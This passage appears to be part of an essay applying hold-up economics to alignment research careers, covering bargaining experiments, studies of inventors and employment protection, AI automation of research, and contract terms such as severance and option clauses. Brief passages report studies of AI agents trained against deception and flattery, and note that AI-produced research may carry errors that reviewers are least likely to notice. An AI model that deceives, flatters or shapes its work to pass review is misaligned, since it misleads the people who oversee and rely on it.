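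The Italian studies count workers whom the employer trained. They don't measure how hard anyone studied, which is the investment e in the model. Protected workers could have learned more on their own while their employers offered fewer courses, so the Italian results do not contradict Wehrheim and colleagues. The results do suggest that protection for permanent staff can reduce investment in everyone else. A laboratory that found it hard to dismiss permanent researchers might fill its new posts with researchers on one-year contracts, who would have little reason to specialise.

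### Hold-up in the laboratory

In an experiment, the economist sets the payoffs and can separate hold-up from the other effects of job security. Yang (2021), in *Experiments on the hold-up problem and delegation*, reviewed 26 such studies published between 1993 and 2020. In a typical version, one participant decides whether to spend money to increase a joint sum. The other then proposes how to divide it, and the investor can usually reject the offer, in which case neither gets any of the sum. An investor who cares only about money would accept almost any offer at that point, so hold-up theory predicts no investment if both players are selfish.

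The experiments found underinvestment, but usually much less than this reasoning predicts. In one, by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson, almost half of the partners proposed a division that repaid the investor's cost and gave both sides the same profit. If researchers could expect such terms, the bargaining gap would disappear, because someone who recovers the full cost of learning and half of what remains does best by choosing the depth that maximises the joint surplus, which is 8.8 in the worked example. But the participants knew what the investment had cost, whereas an organisation often can't tell how much effort a researcher has put in.

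People also disagree about what is fair. Some participants wanted to divide the total equally, regardless of who had paid for it, while others wanted shares in proportion to each person's contribution. A selfish participant could defend whichever rule gave them the most. Researchers and managers could do this even more easily, since they may disagree about who deserves credit for a result.

Promises helped when Ellingsen and Johannesson let the partner send a message before the investment. Nobody who promised a particular division broke the promise. Investors who threatened to reject low offers carried out fewer than half of their threats. Later experiments give conflicting evidence about why people keep promises. They may feel guilty about disappointing someone or dislike going back on their word. Trustworthy people may also simply be more likely to make promises, in which case pressing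 an untrustworthy person for one would achieve little. In these games, the person who made the promise also divided the money. At OpenAI, by contrast, the leaders of the Superalignment team had to ask other executives for the compute that the company had pledged.

Several other conditions changed how much people invested:

- **Reputation.** Information about a partner's past behaviour raised investment somewhat. It reached the efficient level only when partners also had to compete for investors.
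- **Visibility.** Steven Hackett found that people invested 8 to 10 percentage points more when their partner could see the investment. Randolph Sloof and colleagues found the reverse when investing was expensive. This could happen because a partner who can't see whether someone has invested can't be sure how much there is to take.
- **An outside judge.** Investment rose when a randomly chosen third person divided the gains. It fell below the level of the ordinary two-person game when third persons earned more each time the investor's partner selected them.

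A contract can encourage investment even when it lets the buyer decline to buy. Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?*, tested this with 490 participants. A seller could spend 8 euros to raise an item's value to the buyer from 10 to 22 euros. Without a contract, the seller invested in 41.5% of pairs. When the buyer had an option to buy at 15 euros and no other sale was possible, this rose to 90.9%. The buyer would pay 15 euros only for the improved item, so the seller had to invest to make a sale. When the contract instead required the buyer to pay 15 euros whether or not the item had been improved, the seller invested in only 23.4% of pairs, including those in which someone refused the contract.

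Hoppe and Schmitz also tried an option that the buyer could decline and replace with a new offer. In theory this is as bad as having no contract, because the buyer can wait until the seller has spent the 8 euros and then offer almost nothing. Yet 67.2% of pairs invested. Hoppe and Schmitz think the original price shaped what each side felt entitled to, so buyers were reluctant to offer much less.

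AI agents did not respond in this way. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (October 2026), Yao, Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play a game with the same structure, instructing each to maximise its side's profit. Sellers invested in all 288 games with an option that ruled out a new offer and in none of the 864 games with a renegotiable option, a non-binding reference price or no contract. Removing the instruction to maximise profit did not change investment. The sellers stopped investing when Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that it was no longer profitable, so they were not just repeating a rule that options protect investment. The games were one-shot and the payoffs were explicit, so the agents might behave differently in a long relationship. The contrast with Hoppe and Schmitz's participants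 suggests that the renegotiable contract had worked through people's sense of fairness, since it gave neither side a financial reason to invest.

The human participants were students, who typically made a quick decision about a small sum. A researcher deciding how to spend two years has more to lose and more time to think about what an employer might do later. Fairness may also matter less when the organisation could put its computers to another use worth millions. The experiments therefore show that a model that assumes purely selfish bargaining probably exaggerates underinvestment, but they cannot give a realistic value of β for a research laboratory.

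### From patents to research agendas

Dismissal laws protect a person's job at one firm. A research agenda can end while everyone who worked on it keeps their job, as Rosie Campbell's experience at OpenAI illustrates, and it can continue at another employer after a researcher leaves. Academic tenure likewise protects the professor but not the topic. If researchers respond as the inventors studied by Wehrheim and colleagues did, a secure job might lead them to master their employer's private models and software instead of an agenda that many laboratories share. Encouraging them to learn an agenda in depth would require protecting the agenda as well as the job.

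Patents also differ from most alignment research in who can use the result. An employer normally owns its inventors' patents and can stop rivals from using the technology. This may help explain why Wehrheim, Melero and Palomeras also found, according to IESE Insight, that receiving a patent made early-career inventors 23% less likely to change employer. By contrast, another laboratory can freely use the method in a published interpretability paper and can hire its author to extend it. Open publication should therefore improve the researcher's outside option and weaken hold-up, though it does less for someone whose published methods no other employer wants.

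Patents measure value less well in alignment research than in industry. Wehrheim and colleagues found that protected inventors' work was worth more to their employers, but that measure leaves out spillovers. A researcher who proves that a promising method cannot work may save several laboratories years of effort without producing anything to patent. Patent data could therefore miss a large rise in depth.

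The employers also differ. Both of the main American studies cover established, publicly traded companies, mostly before 2000. Many alignment researchers work at young companies, charities or universities, often on short grants. An established company that could not easily dismiss an inventor could move them to another product or project. A charity with one agenda and one year of funding could have to let everyone go even if it had promised never to dismiss anyone in bad faith.

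## Whether cancellation risk makes alignment research shallower

The studies of inventors suggest that people learn more about their employer's technology when their jobs are secure. To conclude from this that insecure agendas make alignment research shallower, one would have to establish four things:

1. Researchers expect their agenda to end early, or their terms to get worse once they have specialised.
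2. They respond by learning less of what the agenda needs.
3. No other motive, such as a wish to make AI safe, makes up for this.
4. The lost depth would have been worth having, given the real chance that the agenda fails.

No known study has tested this argument on alignment researchers. The evidence for each step is indirect, and shallow research could have several other causes.

### What researchers expect

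After the closures at OpenAI and ARIA's change of plan, a researcher could reasonably doubt that an agenda will last. Grants are no more certain. AISI's international fund, *The Alignment Project*, offered up to £1 million for alignment research. The fund has closed to applications and is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Funders also change their minds about what to support. A forum post called *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* reported informal remarks from grantmakers who had come to see less value in paying to train junior people.

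All this makes pessimism reasonable, but it doesn't reveal what chance researchers actually give their own agendas.

Fear of hard bargaining probably depends on seniority. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety, who described many talented junior candidates and too few senior people to supervise them. Experienced researchers can therefore ask for a lot, while newcomers are easy to replace. Newcomers also have most of their learning ahead of them, so hold-up should discourage depth more at the start of a career than later.

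### First-hand accounts

A few researchers have described how funding affected their work. Two did so in comments on a much-discussed post about the field's failings by John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher.

One commenter had left alignment research and partly blamed funders, who had said they were desperate for talent. Two years later, after the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency fortune had paid for some of this work, funders wanted tangible results in a few narrow areas and would not support interpretability. As in the model, someone committed to a field and then the terms changed. But the commenter describes leaving, not staying and learning less. Funders who have lost money may also have good reason to narrow their priorities.

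The other commenter said junior researchers have an incentive to keep turning out papers for longer than they should. This commenter had recently stopped, and would have done so sooner without short grants that required visible progress. They recommended that anyone with stable funding, such as a doctoral student, do more of their learning early. This testimony comes closest to the second step of the argument because it directly connects short funding to less study. But the commenter was worried about having something to show at the next application, not about an employer taking the rewards of what they had learned.

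*I'm leaving AI alignment* describes its writer's four years of trying to become an alignment researcher, with funding for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. It calls funding the main requirement, but also says that people treated the writer well and that nobody else should have acted differently.

An organisation's decision to stop can also discourage people who never worked there. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pioneered mathematical work on the foundations of rational agency. A researcher it had once supported wrote that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people decided that all such approaches were doomed. In the model, these people lowered their estimate of v, the skill's value inside the agenda, so they would have learned less even with guaranteed funding.

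These accounts show that the mechanism is plausible, but not that it is common. People with a grievance are more likely to comment on a post about what went wrong, and nobody has collected comparable accounts from researchers who specialised and were glad they did.

### Selection for easy problems

Wentworth (2024) argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of those most likely to decide whether humanity survives. He attributed this mainly to who stays in the field.

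He imagines two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge their claims. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Neither chooses to learn less out of concern that an agenda might be cancelled.

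Such selection can change a field quickly. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 60% of the first group and 20% of the second leave. After three years, about 3 people remain on the hard problems and 26 on the easy ones. The share working on hard problems has fallen from 50% to 11%, although nobody has changed how much they study.

Wentworth also describes researchers who "flinch away" from hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check it. She wonders for a few seconds how to manage without reliable sensors, can't see where to start, and returns to something easier. Wentworth thinks people need years of technical study, roughly to the level of a postdoctoral physicist, before they can see how to approach such problems. If this is right, a lack of depth leads researchers to choose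 easier problems, which in turn keeps them from gaining depth.

Many researchers reject the diagnosis. One later reviewer of Wentworth's post wrote that much of the supposed avoidance of hard problems is sensible, because people should put more effort into problems on which they can make progress. The reviewer also thought Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. Another commenter doubted that people flinch from hard problems, since the field rewards anyone who points out an important new difficulty. Wentworth acknowledged that the selection model doesn't rule out the easy problems being the right ones.

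### Researchers who don't build on one another's work

Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled people would not finish the work in anywhere near a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new researcher with a strong vision starts a new direction. One example he gave was Kosoy, whose work did not overlap with that of four other leading researchers. If every approach needed 30 years of study, starting more of them would not produce the first success any sooner.

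Soares thought it was normal in a new field for each agenda to have only one or two people who understand it. The range of possible ideas is very wide, and few people share the intuitions that make a particular one seem promising. If he is right, the field can be shallow even if its individual researchers are not.

Soares's explanation is compatible with the hold-up argument and could strengthen it, because rival employers offer the least protection to people working on tiny agendas. It fits less well for agendas such as sparse coding, where researchers share benchmarks and software and regularly test one another's claims.

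### Early papers and short horizons

Researchers who need papers for their next application will prefer projects that finish quickly, but the limited survey evidence doesn't suggest that this pressure dominates. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asked experts in AI safety and ethics what prevented them from doing research with human participants. The experts ranked lack of time first, followed by funding and access to participants. Career and publication pressures did not rate highly overall, although they were severe for some. The question covered only one kind of research, and a shortage of time may result from the need to publish.

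Employers may also care less about papers than applicants think. MATS Research's interviewees put most weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a reference from a colleague they trusted. A close colleague can recognise depth that a list of publications doesn't show. But a researcher who relies on such references is best known to a small group, and being known to that group may not help if its agenda ends.

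Some researchers may think there is little time left before AI transforms their work or the world. If a skill takes two years to learn, someone who expects to have seven useful years from now can use it for five, while someone who expects three can use it for only one, even if their employer is reliable.

The explanations differ in what they imply would happen if a funder guaranteed an agenda for five years and changed nothing else.

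| Cause of shallow work | Likely effect of the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Fear of cancellation | The same people study the agenda more deeply |
| Hard bargaining over rewards | Little change, or a larger bargaining gap |
| Selection for easy problems | More people stay on hard problems, but each studies as before |
| Researchers each start a new direction | Few people join the guaranteed agenda |
| Pressure for early papers | Little change, unless funders also stop asking for early results |
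| Little time left | Little change |

### Researchers who care about the results

Many people choose alignment research because they want AI to be safe. Such a researcher values what the skill achieves, whoever gets the credit or the money. Suppose they value each unit of benefit that goes to the organisation at a fraction m of a unit of their own. Their effective bargaining share becomes

β + m(1 − β).

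With β at 0.5 and m at 0.8, this is 0.9. In the worked example, the researcher's depth rises from 6.4 to about 8.3, and the bargaining gap shrinks from 2.4 to about 0.5. Hard bargaining can still leave a committed researcher badly paid, but it has little effect on how much they learn. This depends on trust in the organisation, because a researcher who thinks it will use the results badly has a lower m.

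Motivation gives less protection against cancellation, because cancellation prevents the results. A researcher who gets the whole value of the skill has more to lose, and so reduces their investment more when the agenda's chance of continuing (p) falls.

| Bargaining share | Depth when p is 0.8 | Depth when p is 0.5 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| β = 1 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 1.8 |

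The committed researcher still learns more in both cases. If p has fallen because the agenda's prospects are worse, the joint optimum also falls from 8.8 to 7.0, and the researcher has cut back by the right amount. If p has fallen because the organisation closes agendas worth continuing, the optimum stays at 8.8 and the whole fall of 1.8 is a loss. Careless cancellation is therefore a bigger threat to depth than hard bargaining in a field of highly motivated people.

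The table assumes that the skill keeps 40% of its value when the agenda ends. For a researcher who cares about safety, the share kept depends on the next job. If the only other work that uses the skill has nothing to do with safety, λ might be 0.2 for that researcher, even if the salary is good. The same fall in p would then reduce depth by 2.4. If other safety work can use much of the skill, the researcher loses less. A researcher who is committed to safety, rather than to a particular agenda, may also be the first to leave when a better approach appears.

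Nobody has measured β or m for alignment researchers. The third step of the argument is more plausible when people think their organisation may stop the work than when they trust it and fear only hard bargaining, in which case the step is doubtful.

### How AI changes the value of depth

AI can make a skill easier to learn, do part of the work itself, or make a specialist's judgement more valuable. It may also shorten the time for which the skill is useful. Each of these effects alters the researcher's choice, as the worked example shows with p at 0.8 and β at 0.5.

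| Effect of AI | Value per unit inside the agenda | Value per unit outside | Researcher's choice | Joint optimum | Bargaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| AI does part of the specialist's work | 7 | 4 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| AI makes the specialist's judgement more valuable | 14 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Learning costs half as much | 10 | 4 | 12.8 | 17.6 | 4.8 |
| Learning costs half as much, but the skill lasts half as long | 5 | 2 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 2.4 |

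When AI replaces part of a skill, researchers develop that skill less deeply, but most of the decline is efficient and the bargaining gap shrinks. Hold-up becomes more serious for skills that AI makes more valuable. In the last row of the table, the effects of easier learning and the skill's shorter useful life cancel out exactly.

Some specialist work has lost value. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, read the scores and tried again. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. All had written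 a paper on at least one of the ten problems.

People proposed ideas for seven of the problems, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the best of about 150 AI attempts will be partly due to luck. The agents also had benchmarks they could use to check whether a method had worked. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine the methods the agents find. On problems like these, a few years of specialised experience no longer seems to help a researcher much in thinking of the next method to try.

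In March 2026, Africa predicted in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that within 6 to 12 months AI would do nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment, such as training a sparse autoencoder with given settings. He expected slower progress on working out what a feature represents, and slower still on turning a vague worry into a precise question. He recommended that funders invest in researchers with good judgement instead of paying people to carry out experiments.

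Africa also thought that well-defined theoretical work might lag behind experimental work by 6 to 12 months. That estimate now looks too cautious. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports that OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science in October of that year. For a theorist on the learning-theoretic agenda, skill in proving a stated theorem may lose value sooner than skill in deciding which theorem would matter for safety.

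Young mathematicians have already reacted. Brandenberger and colleagues surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, almost all before that release, and 69.9% of those who answered the question said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. One wondered what value they would bring to a permanent post in five or ten years. Others were considering more applied subjects, and one was considering a move into AI safety. The survey was informal and spread by word of mouth, and its questions were about careers, not how deeply people were studying. Still, it shows that researchers can quickly lose confidence in a specialism even when no employer has cancelled anything.

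*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracked records for seven problems in algorithmic efficiency, including chess software and data compression. By August, none showed a speed-up comparable to those in mathematics and software vulnerability discovery.

AI agents have also had trouble with open-ended research. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the main questions from two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day, often after testing them on poor data, and answered criticism by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Two papers are a very small sample, the reviewers knew AI had written the papers, and newer models may do better.

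Alignment may need human judgement for longer than other fields because its mistakes are harder to detect. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that nobody can safely test a dangerous system by releasing it to see what it does, so researchers have to judge from indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. They also have to combine results that may share the same hidden flaw. When AI systems learn to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to notice.

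A reviewer who knows an agenda's methods thoroughly might catch more of these errors, which would make depth more valuable. But Bowkis and colleagues also stress that expert judgement can be systematically wrong on such questions. Nineteenth-century physicists knew a lot about light but still widely believed it travelled through an invisible aether.

Employers seem to expect judgement to become more valuable. MATS Research's interviewees mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments within an existing agenda, but most technical organisations expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years. They also reported that senior engineers got much more from AI tools than junior ones, who tended to accept badly designed code. So AI may make an unfamiliar method easier to use without making it easier to understand.

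It is less clear whether this judgement is agenda-specific. If a researcher can learn to choose good problems in one agenda and then do so in another, λ is high and hold-up matters little. Google DeepMind's interpretability team believes its members' judgement transferred this way. If good judgement instead depends on years of experience with one set of methods, AI may increase underinvestment by making that experience more valuable while employers can still end the agenda.

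Evidence from other sciences is mixed. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* found that 35.5% of authors published in a field new to them in 2025, up from 30.4% in 2022. If AI has made switching fields easier, it helps researchers with shallow and deep knowledge alike, so in the model it doesn't change anyone's incentive to learn.

Within teams, however, people seem to be specialising. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) examined statements of who did what on about 117,000 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*. After ChatGPT's release, each researcher did fewer kinds of task and shared fewer of them with co-authors, especially in newly formed teams. This may make each person harder to replace, but a narrower role doesn't necessarily mean deeper knowledge. Comparing papers from before and after 2022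 also can't prove that AI caused the change.

### The case for breadth

If researchers do avoid specialising, that might benefit the field, because alignment is young and experts disagree about which problems matter most. One critic of Wentworth's post suspected that persisting too long with a mistaken approach had done as much harm as choosing easy problems.

Suppose a researcher has six years to work, and exactly one of four equally promising agendas will turn out to be useful. Committing to one immediately gives an average of 1.5 years of useful work. Spending the first year studying all four leaves five years, but is the better plan if it raises the chance of picking the right agenda from 25% to more than 30%. If the chance rises to 50%, the average is 2.5 years.

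The example favours breadth first and depth later, because the five later years are worth little if the researcher never learns the chosen agenda properly. MATS Research's interviewees likewise wanted researchers to know the main threats, the assumptions behind different agendas and the economics of computing, and to get better technical training.

Research on mathematicians gives some support for specializing early. In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili studied the effects of the Soviet Union's collapse, after which a large body of Soviet results reached mathematicians elsewhere. Some subfields, such as integral equations, changed much more than others. They compared specialists, who had published in only one subfield during the 1980s, with the 10% of mathematicians whose work was most varied.

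In slow-moving subfields, specialists' citation-weighted output fell by about 22% relative to generalists'. In fast-moving ones, it rose by roughly 40% relative to generalists', a change about 83% more favourable to specialists than in slow-moving subfields. Specialists there also became more popular as collaborators. Teodoridis and colleagues argue that specialists could absorb and use the new results sooner, while generalists struggled to keep up with several subjects at once.

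Fast change may favour depth less in alignment than it did in mathematics, because the Soviet results added to what specialists already knew and did not make the theory of integral equations obsolete. New findings in alignment sometimes do make specialised knowledge obsolete, as they did for people who had spent years making sparse autoencoders more accurate. A mathematical subfield is also much broader than most research agendas, so its specialists might be better compared to a researcher who knows interpretability thoroughly but doesn't depend on any one of its methods.

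Deep knowledge of an agenda can be useful even if the agenda fails. Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders were convincing because the team knew the method well, which made it hard for critics to blame poor technique. If nobody learns an agenda properly, researchers may abandon good ideas too soon and keep working on bad ones for too long.

### What would settle the question

A survey could measure how likely researchers think their agenda is to be running in two years, how much of their skill they think would be useful elsewhere, and how much of the benefit from further study they expect to receive. Such a survey is feasible, since Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop got answers from about 125 alignment researchers in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. But people who already know an agenda well may be more optimistic about it, and a correlation between knowledge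 and optimism would not show which came first.

A randomized experiment would better show whether cancellation risk makes research shallower. A funder could randomly assign suitable applicants to one-year or three-year grants with the same annual budget and reporting rules. Before and after the first year, specialists who didn't know who had which grant would test how well each person understood the agenda, for example by asking them to find a subtle error in a proof or an experiment. This would measure understanding better than counting papers or hours of study. With about 125 people split evenly between the two grants, the study could reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, but would probably miss a small one.

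A funder would test the effect of p by offering longer grants. To test for hold-up, it would have to keep grant length the same and give some researchers a firmer claim to the credit, computing and choice of problems that their work earns. The study would also have to keep tracking researchers who leave, because otherwise selection of the kind Wentworth describes could be mistaken for a change in how much people learn.

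A separate test could show whether the extra depth is worth having. Specialists and strong generalists would review the same AI-generated alignment research, some of it containing known errors. If the specialists found no more errors than the generalists, their extra knowledge would not be helping them review AI-generated research, one of the tasks people still expect to require it.

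## Contract terms that could protect investment in skills

An organisation cannot write into a contract how deeply its researchers must learn an agenda, because no court could check it, but it can commit in writing to what it will pay if it closes the agenda, when it must promote someone, who may keep the code, and how much computing a team will get. In the worked example, the researcher chooses a depth of 6.4 when 8.8 would be best for the two sides together. Some of these terms would narrow that gap, some would only stop the organisation from closing agendas too readily, and a badly chosen one could make researchers learn less.

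### Severance pay

The organisation could promise the researcher a fixed sum if it closes the agenda. The sum is the same at any depth of study, so another unit of study earns no more than before. A researcher who doesn't mind risk still chooses a depth of 6.4.

For a researcher who dislikes risk, the payment works as insurance. When k, the dislike of risk, is 0.1, depth is about 5.6 without the payment. A payment of 19.2 would leave this researcher equally well off whether the agenda continued or ended, and depth would return to 6.4.

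Severance also addresses the cancellation gap, because it changes the organisation's decision. In the earlier cancellation example, the organisation closed an agenda worth 38.4 to the two sides together because it expected only 19.2 from continuing and had to give up resources worth 25. If closing also cost it 19.2 in severance, it would continue. It would still close an agenda that needed resources worth 45, which is the right decision because 45 exceeds the joint value of 38.4. If severance raised the continuation probability from 0.8 to 0.9, the researcher would choose a depth of 6.7. The right payment would then be the researcher's loss at that depth, which is 3 × 6.7, or about 20.

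A larger severance payment can do harm by leading the organisation to keep an agenda that is worth less than the resources it needs. With severance of 40, the organisation would keep an agenda worth 40 even if it needed resources worth 55, because closing it would cost more than the 15 lost by continuing.

The clause should pay out when the organisation closes the agenda but not when the researcher resigns, because researchers could otherwise collect the money by quitting. But the organisation could then avoid paying by cutting a team's computing resources until its members resigned. To prevent this, the contract should treat a large cut in resources as a closure, which requires it to state clearly what resources the team was due.

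### Compensation for lost skills

The payment could instead depend on what the researcher loses. When someone breaks a commercial contract, courts commonly award expectation damages, which aim to leave the victim as well off as if the other side had performed. Suppose that, if the agenda ends, the organisation has to top up the researcher's return to the skill's full inside value of 10 per unit. The researcher then gets 10 per unit either way and chooses a depth of 10. This is too deep, because the agenda has a one-in-five chance of ending, and the skill would then be worth only 4 per unit.

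Steven Shavell in 1980 and William Rogerson in 1984 showed that standard legal remedies can lead people to invest too much, which is known as overreliance. Someone who will be fully compensated has no reason to allow for the chance that the other side will sensibly withdraw. In this example, overreliance wastes less than hold-up does. The joint surplus is 38 with overreliance, at a depth of 10, and 35.84 with hold-up, at a depth of 6.4, compared with 38.72 at the best depth. The practical obstacle to using these remedies is that the court would have to know how much the researcher had learned.

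The organisation could also give the researcher all the extra value while the agenda lasts and no compensation afterwards. Depth would then be 8.8, but the organisation would get no return on its own investment. It would also gain nothing by continuing the agenda, so it would close it as soon as it found another use for the computers. Severance would have to rise to about 53 to prevent that.

| Term | Researcher's return per unit if the agenda continues | Return per unit if it ends | Depth chosen | Joint optimum |
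|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special term | 7 | 4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Fixed severance, p still 0.8 | 7 | 4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Fixed severance that raises p to 0.9 | 7 | 4 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Compensation for the researcher's own lost share | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8.8 |
| All extra value while the agenda lasts | 10 | 4 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Full inside value in either case | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8.8 |

### Promising part of the work

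A researcher learns too little without a contract and too much under one that gives full protection. Edlin and Reichelstein, in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, showed that a simple contract between these extremes can lead to the right amount of investment. In their model, two sides sign a contract for a fixed quantity at a fixed price, and the seller then invests to reduce production costs. Later, both sides learn how much trade is worthwhile and can renegotiate.

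Suppose an organisation hires a researcher to run a series of safety tests. Each unit of depth is worth 4 to the researcher whatever happens, and saves the researcher effort worth a further 6 if the whole series goes ahead. The probability that the whole series is worth doing is 0.8. Without a contract, the two sides would split the saving and the researcher would choose a depth of 6.4, as before.

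Now suppose they sign a contract for 80% of the series, and a court would order both sides to carry it out unless they agreed otherwise. If the series is worth running, the researcher keeps the whole saving on that 80% but must share the saving on the other 20%. Edlin and Reichelstein call the share given up a hold-up tax, and here it reduces the expected return on each unit of depth by 0.48.

If the series is not worth running, the organisation has to pay the researcher to give up the contract. A skilled researcher can demand more because they could have done the unwanted tests cheaply and made a good profit, so skill earns a return even when it isn't used. This "breach subsidy" adds 0.48, which exactly offsets the tax, and the researcher chooses 8.8. With a contract for the whole series, there would be no tax to offset the subsidy, and the researcher would choose 9.4. If the court awarded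 expectation damages instead of ordering performance, the figure would be 10.

The right share in the example is 80%, regardless of how the two sides divide the gains from renegotiation. In general, the contract should promise the amount of work the two sides expect to be worthwhile. If nobody can do 80% of a project, the contract can promise the whole project only if a verifiable event with an 80% chance of happening occurs.

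A court can order performance by checking only whether each side has delivered and paid, but to award damages it would also have to estimate the researcher's costs. The right share would also fall to two-thirds under damages. Ordering performance also helps when the organisation invests too, for example in better testing software. Edlin and Reichelstein found that, under certain conditions, one contract then leads both sides to invest efficiently. Damages generally cannot do this, because only the victim of a breach gets the subsidy.

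Courts often refuse to order a party to perform a contract, though, and are especially wary of forcing anyone to work for a particular employer. They seem more likely to order a party to provide computing or buy a set of finished tests.

### Who may end the job

Schöndube-Pirchegger (2010) applied similar reasoning to employment in *Corporate Governance, Human Capital Investment, and Job Termination Clauses*. In the paper, an employee can learn to do a job with less effort, but the skill is useless elsewhere, and the manager has all the bargaining power.

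If either side may end the job, the employee learns too little, even with severance pay. When the agreed wage becomes too high for the manager, they can threaten dismissal and offer just enough to cover the severance payment and the employee's effort. An employee who has learned to do the work with less effort gets a lower offer, so the manager gets the benefit of that learning. If neither side may end the job, the manager has to buy the employee out of work that is no longer worth doing, and the employee learns too much. A contract that lets only the employee leave, as academic tenure does, can make learning efficient if the terms for leaving are set correctly.

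The law can also limit dismissals. In *Basic Employment Protection, Bargaining Power, and Economic Outcomes*, Claessens and Ueda (2020) argue that basic protection makes an employer's promises more credible, while rigid protection drives too many firms into bankruptcy. They studied the spread of wrongful-discharge protection across American states and found that it helped knowledge-intensive industries grow. They did not find this effect in industries that spend heavily on research and development, so they think the relevant skills are those of white-collar workers in general. The rise in patents that Acharya and colleagues found therefore may not mean that research organisations would also grow.

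Claessens and Ueda also stress that a bank may press a firm in financial trouble to cut jobs or wages it had promised to protect. A charity that depends on one funder could face similar pressure, so a promise from the charity alone may give researchers little protection.

### Skills that mainly benefit the employer

In the testing example, skill saved the researcher effort. But depth often has other benefits, such as helping a researcher notice a flaw that others would miss. The organisation then gets a better result for the same price.

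If each unit of depth made the series worth 6 more to the organisation instead of saving the researcher 6, the same contracts would have the opposite effect.

| Share of the series under contract | Depth if skill saves the researcher effort | Depth if skill improves the organisation's results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 4 |
| All | 9.4 | 3.4 |

The organisation has already secured the contracted work at a fixed price, so it keeps the whole improvement. The researcher can bargain only over work outside the contract. If the series turns out not to be worth running, better results also reduce what the two sides gain by cancelling it, so the researcher's share of that gain is worth less. With these numbers, a contract increases depth only if more than half of the skill's extra value goes directly to the researcher.

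Hausch and Che (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, found that when an investment directly benefits the other party and the two sides cannot commit not to renegotiate, a contract may be no better than signing nothing and bargaining later. Vercammen, in *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, shows that under a different assumption about what the two sides know, contracts are generally valuable even in this case. But the original result is a serious problem for any scheme that promises researchers a fixed amount of work at a fixed salary.

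### Option contracts

An organisation may be able to recognise a researcher's depth even if it could not prove it in court, and an option contract relies on that recognition. Suppose the contract lets the organisation keep the researcher on the agenda after two years only if it pays a bonus of 52.8 on top of what the researcher could earn elsewhere. By then, each unit of depth is worth 6 to the organisation, so it will pay only if depth has reached 8.8.

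A researcher who reaches 8.8 has an 80% chance of the bonus and comes out 38.7 ahead on average after the cost of learning. One who gives up on the bonus comes out at most 8 ahead, by stopping at 4. The researcher therefore learns the right amount, and the organisation can recover the expected bonus by paying a lower salary during the first two years. A court would only have to check whether the organisation kept the researcher and paid the bonus.

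However, the organisation could let the option lapse and then offer a smaller bonus. Hoppe and Schmitz's human participants often invested despite this risk, but the AI agents studied by Yao and colleagues never did. Such an option may therefore work only if the organisation's managers feel bound by the original figure.

Evans (2005) is more optimistic in *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*. In Evans's contract, one side can set the terms of trade and the other has an option to accept them that never expires. Either side can delay while they renegotiate, and the bargaining has more than one possible outcome, so the two sides can come to expect generous terms after a good investment and poor terms after a bad one. Evans compares this to a job in which the employer gives instructions and the employee can in effect strike for better terms.

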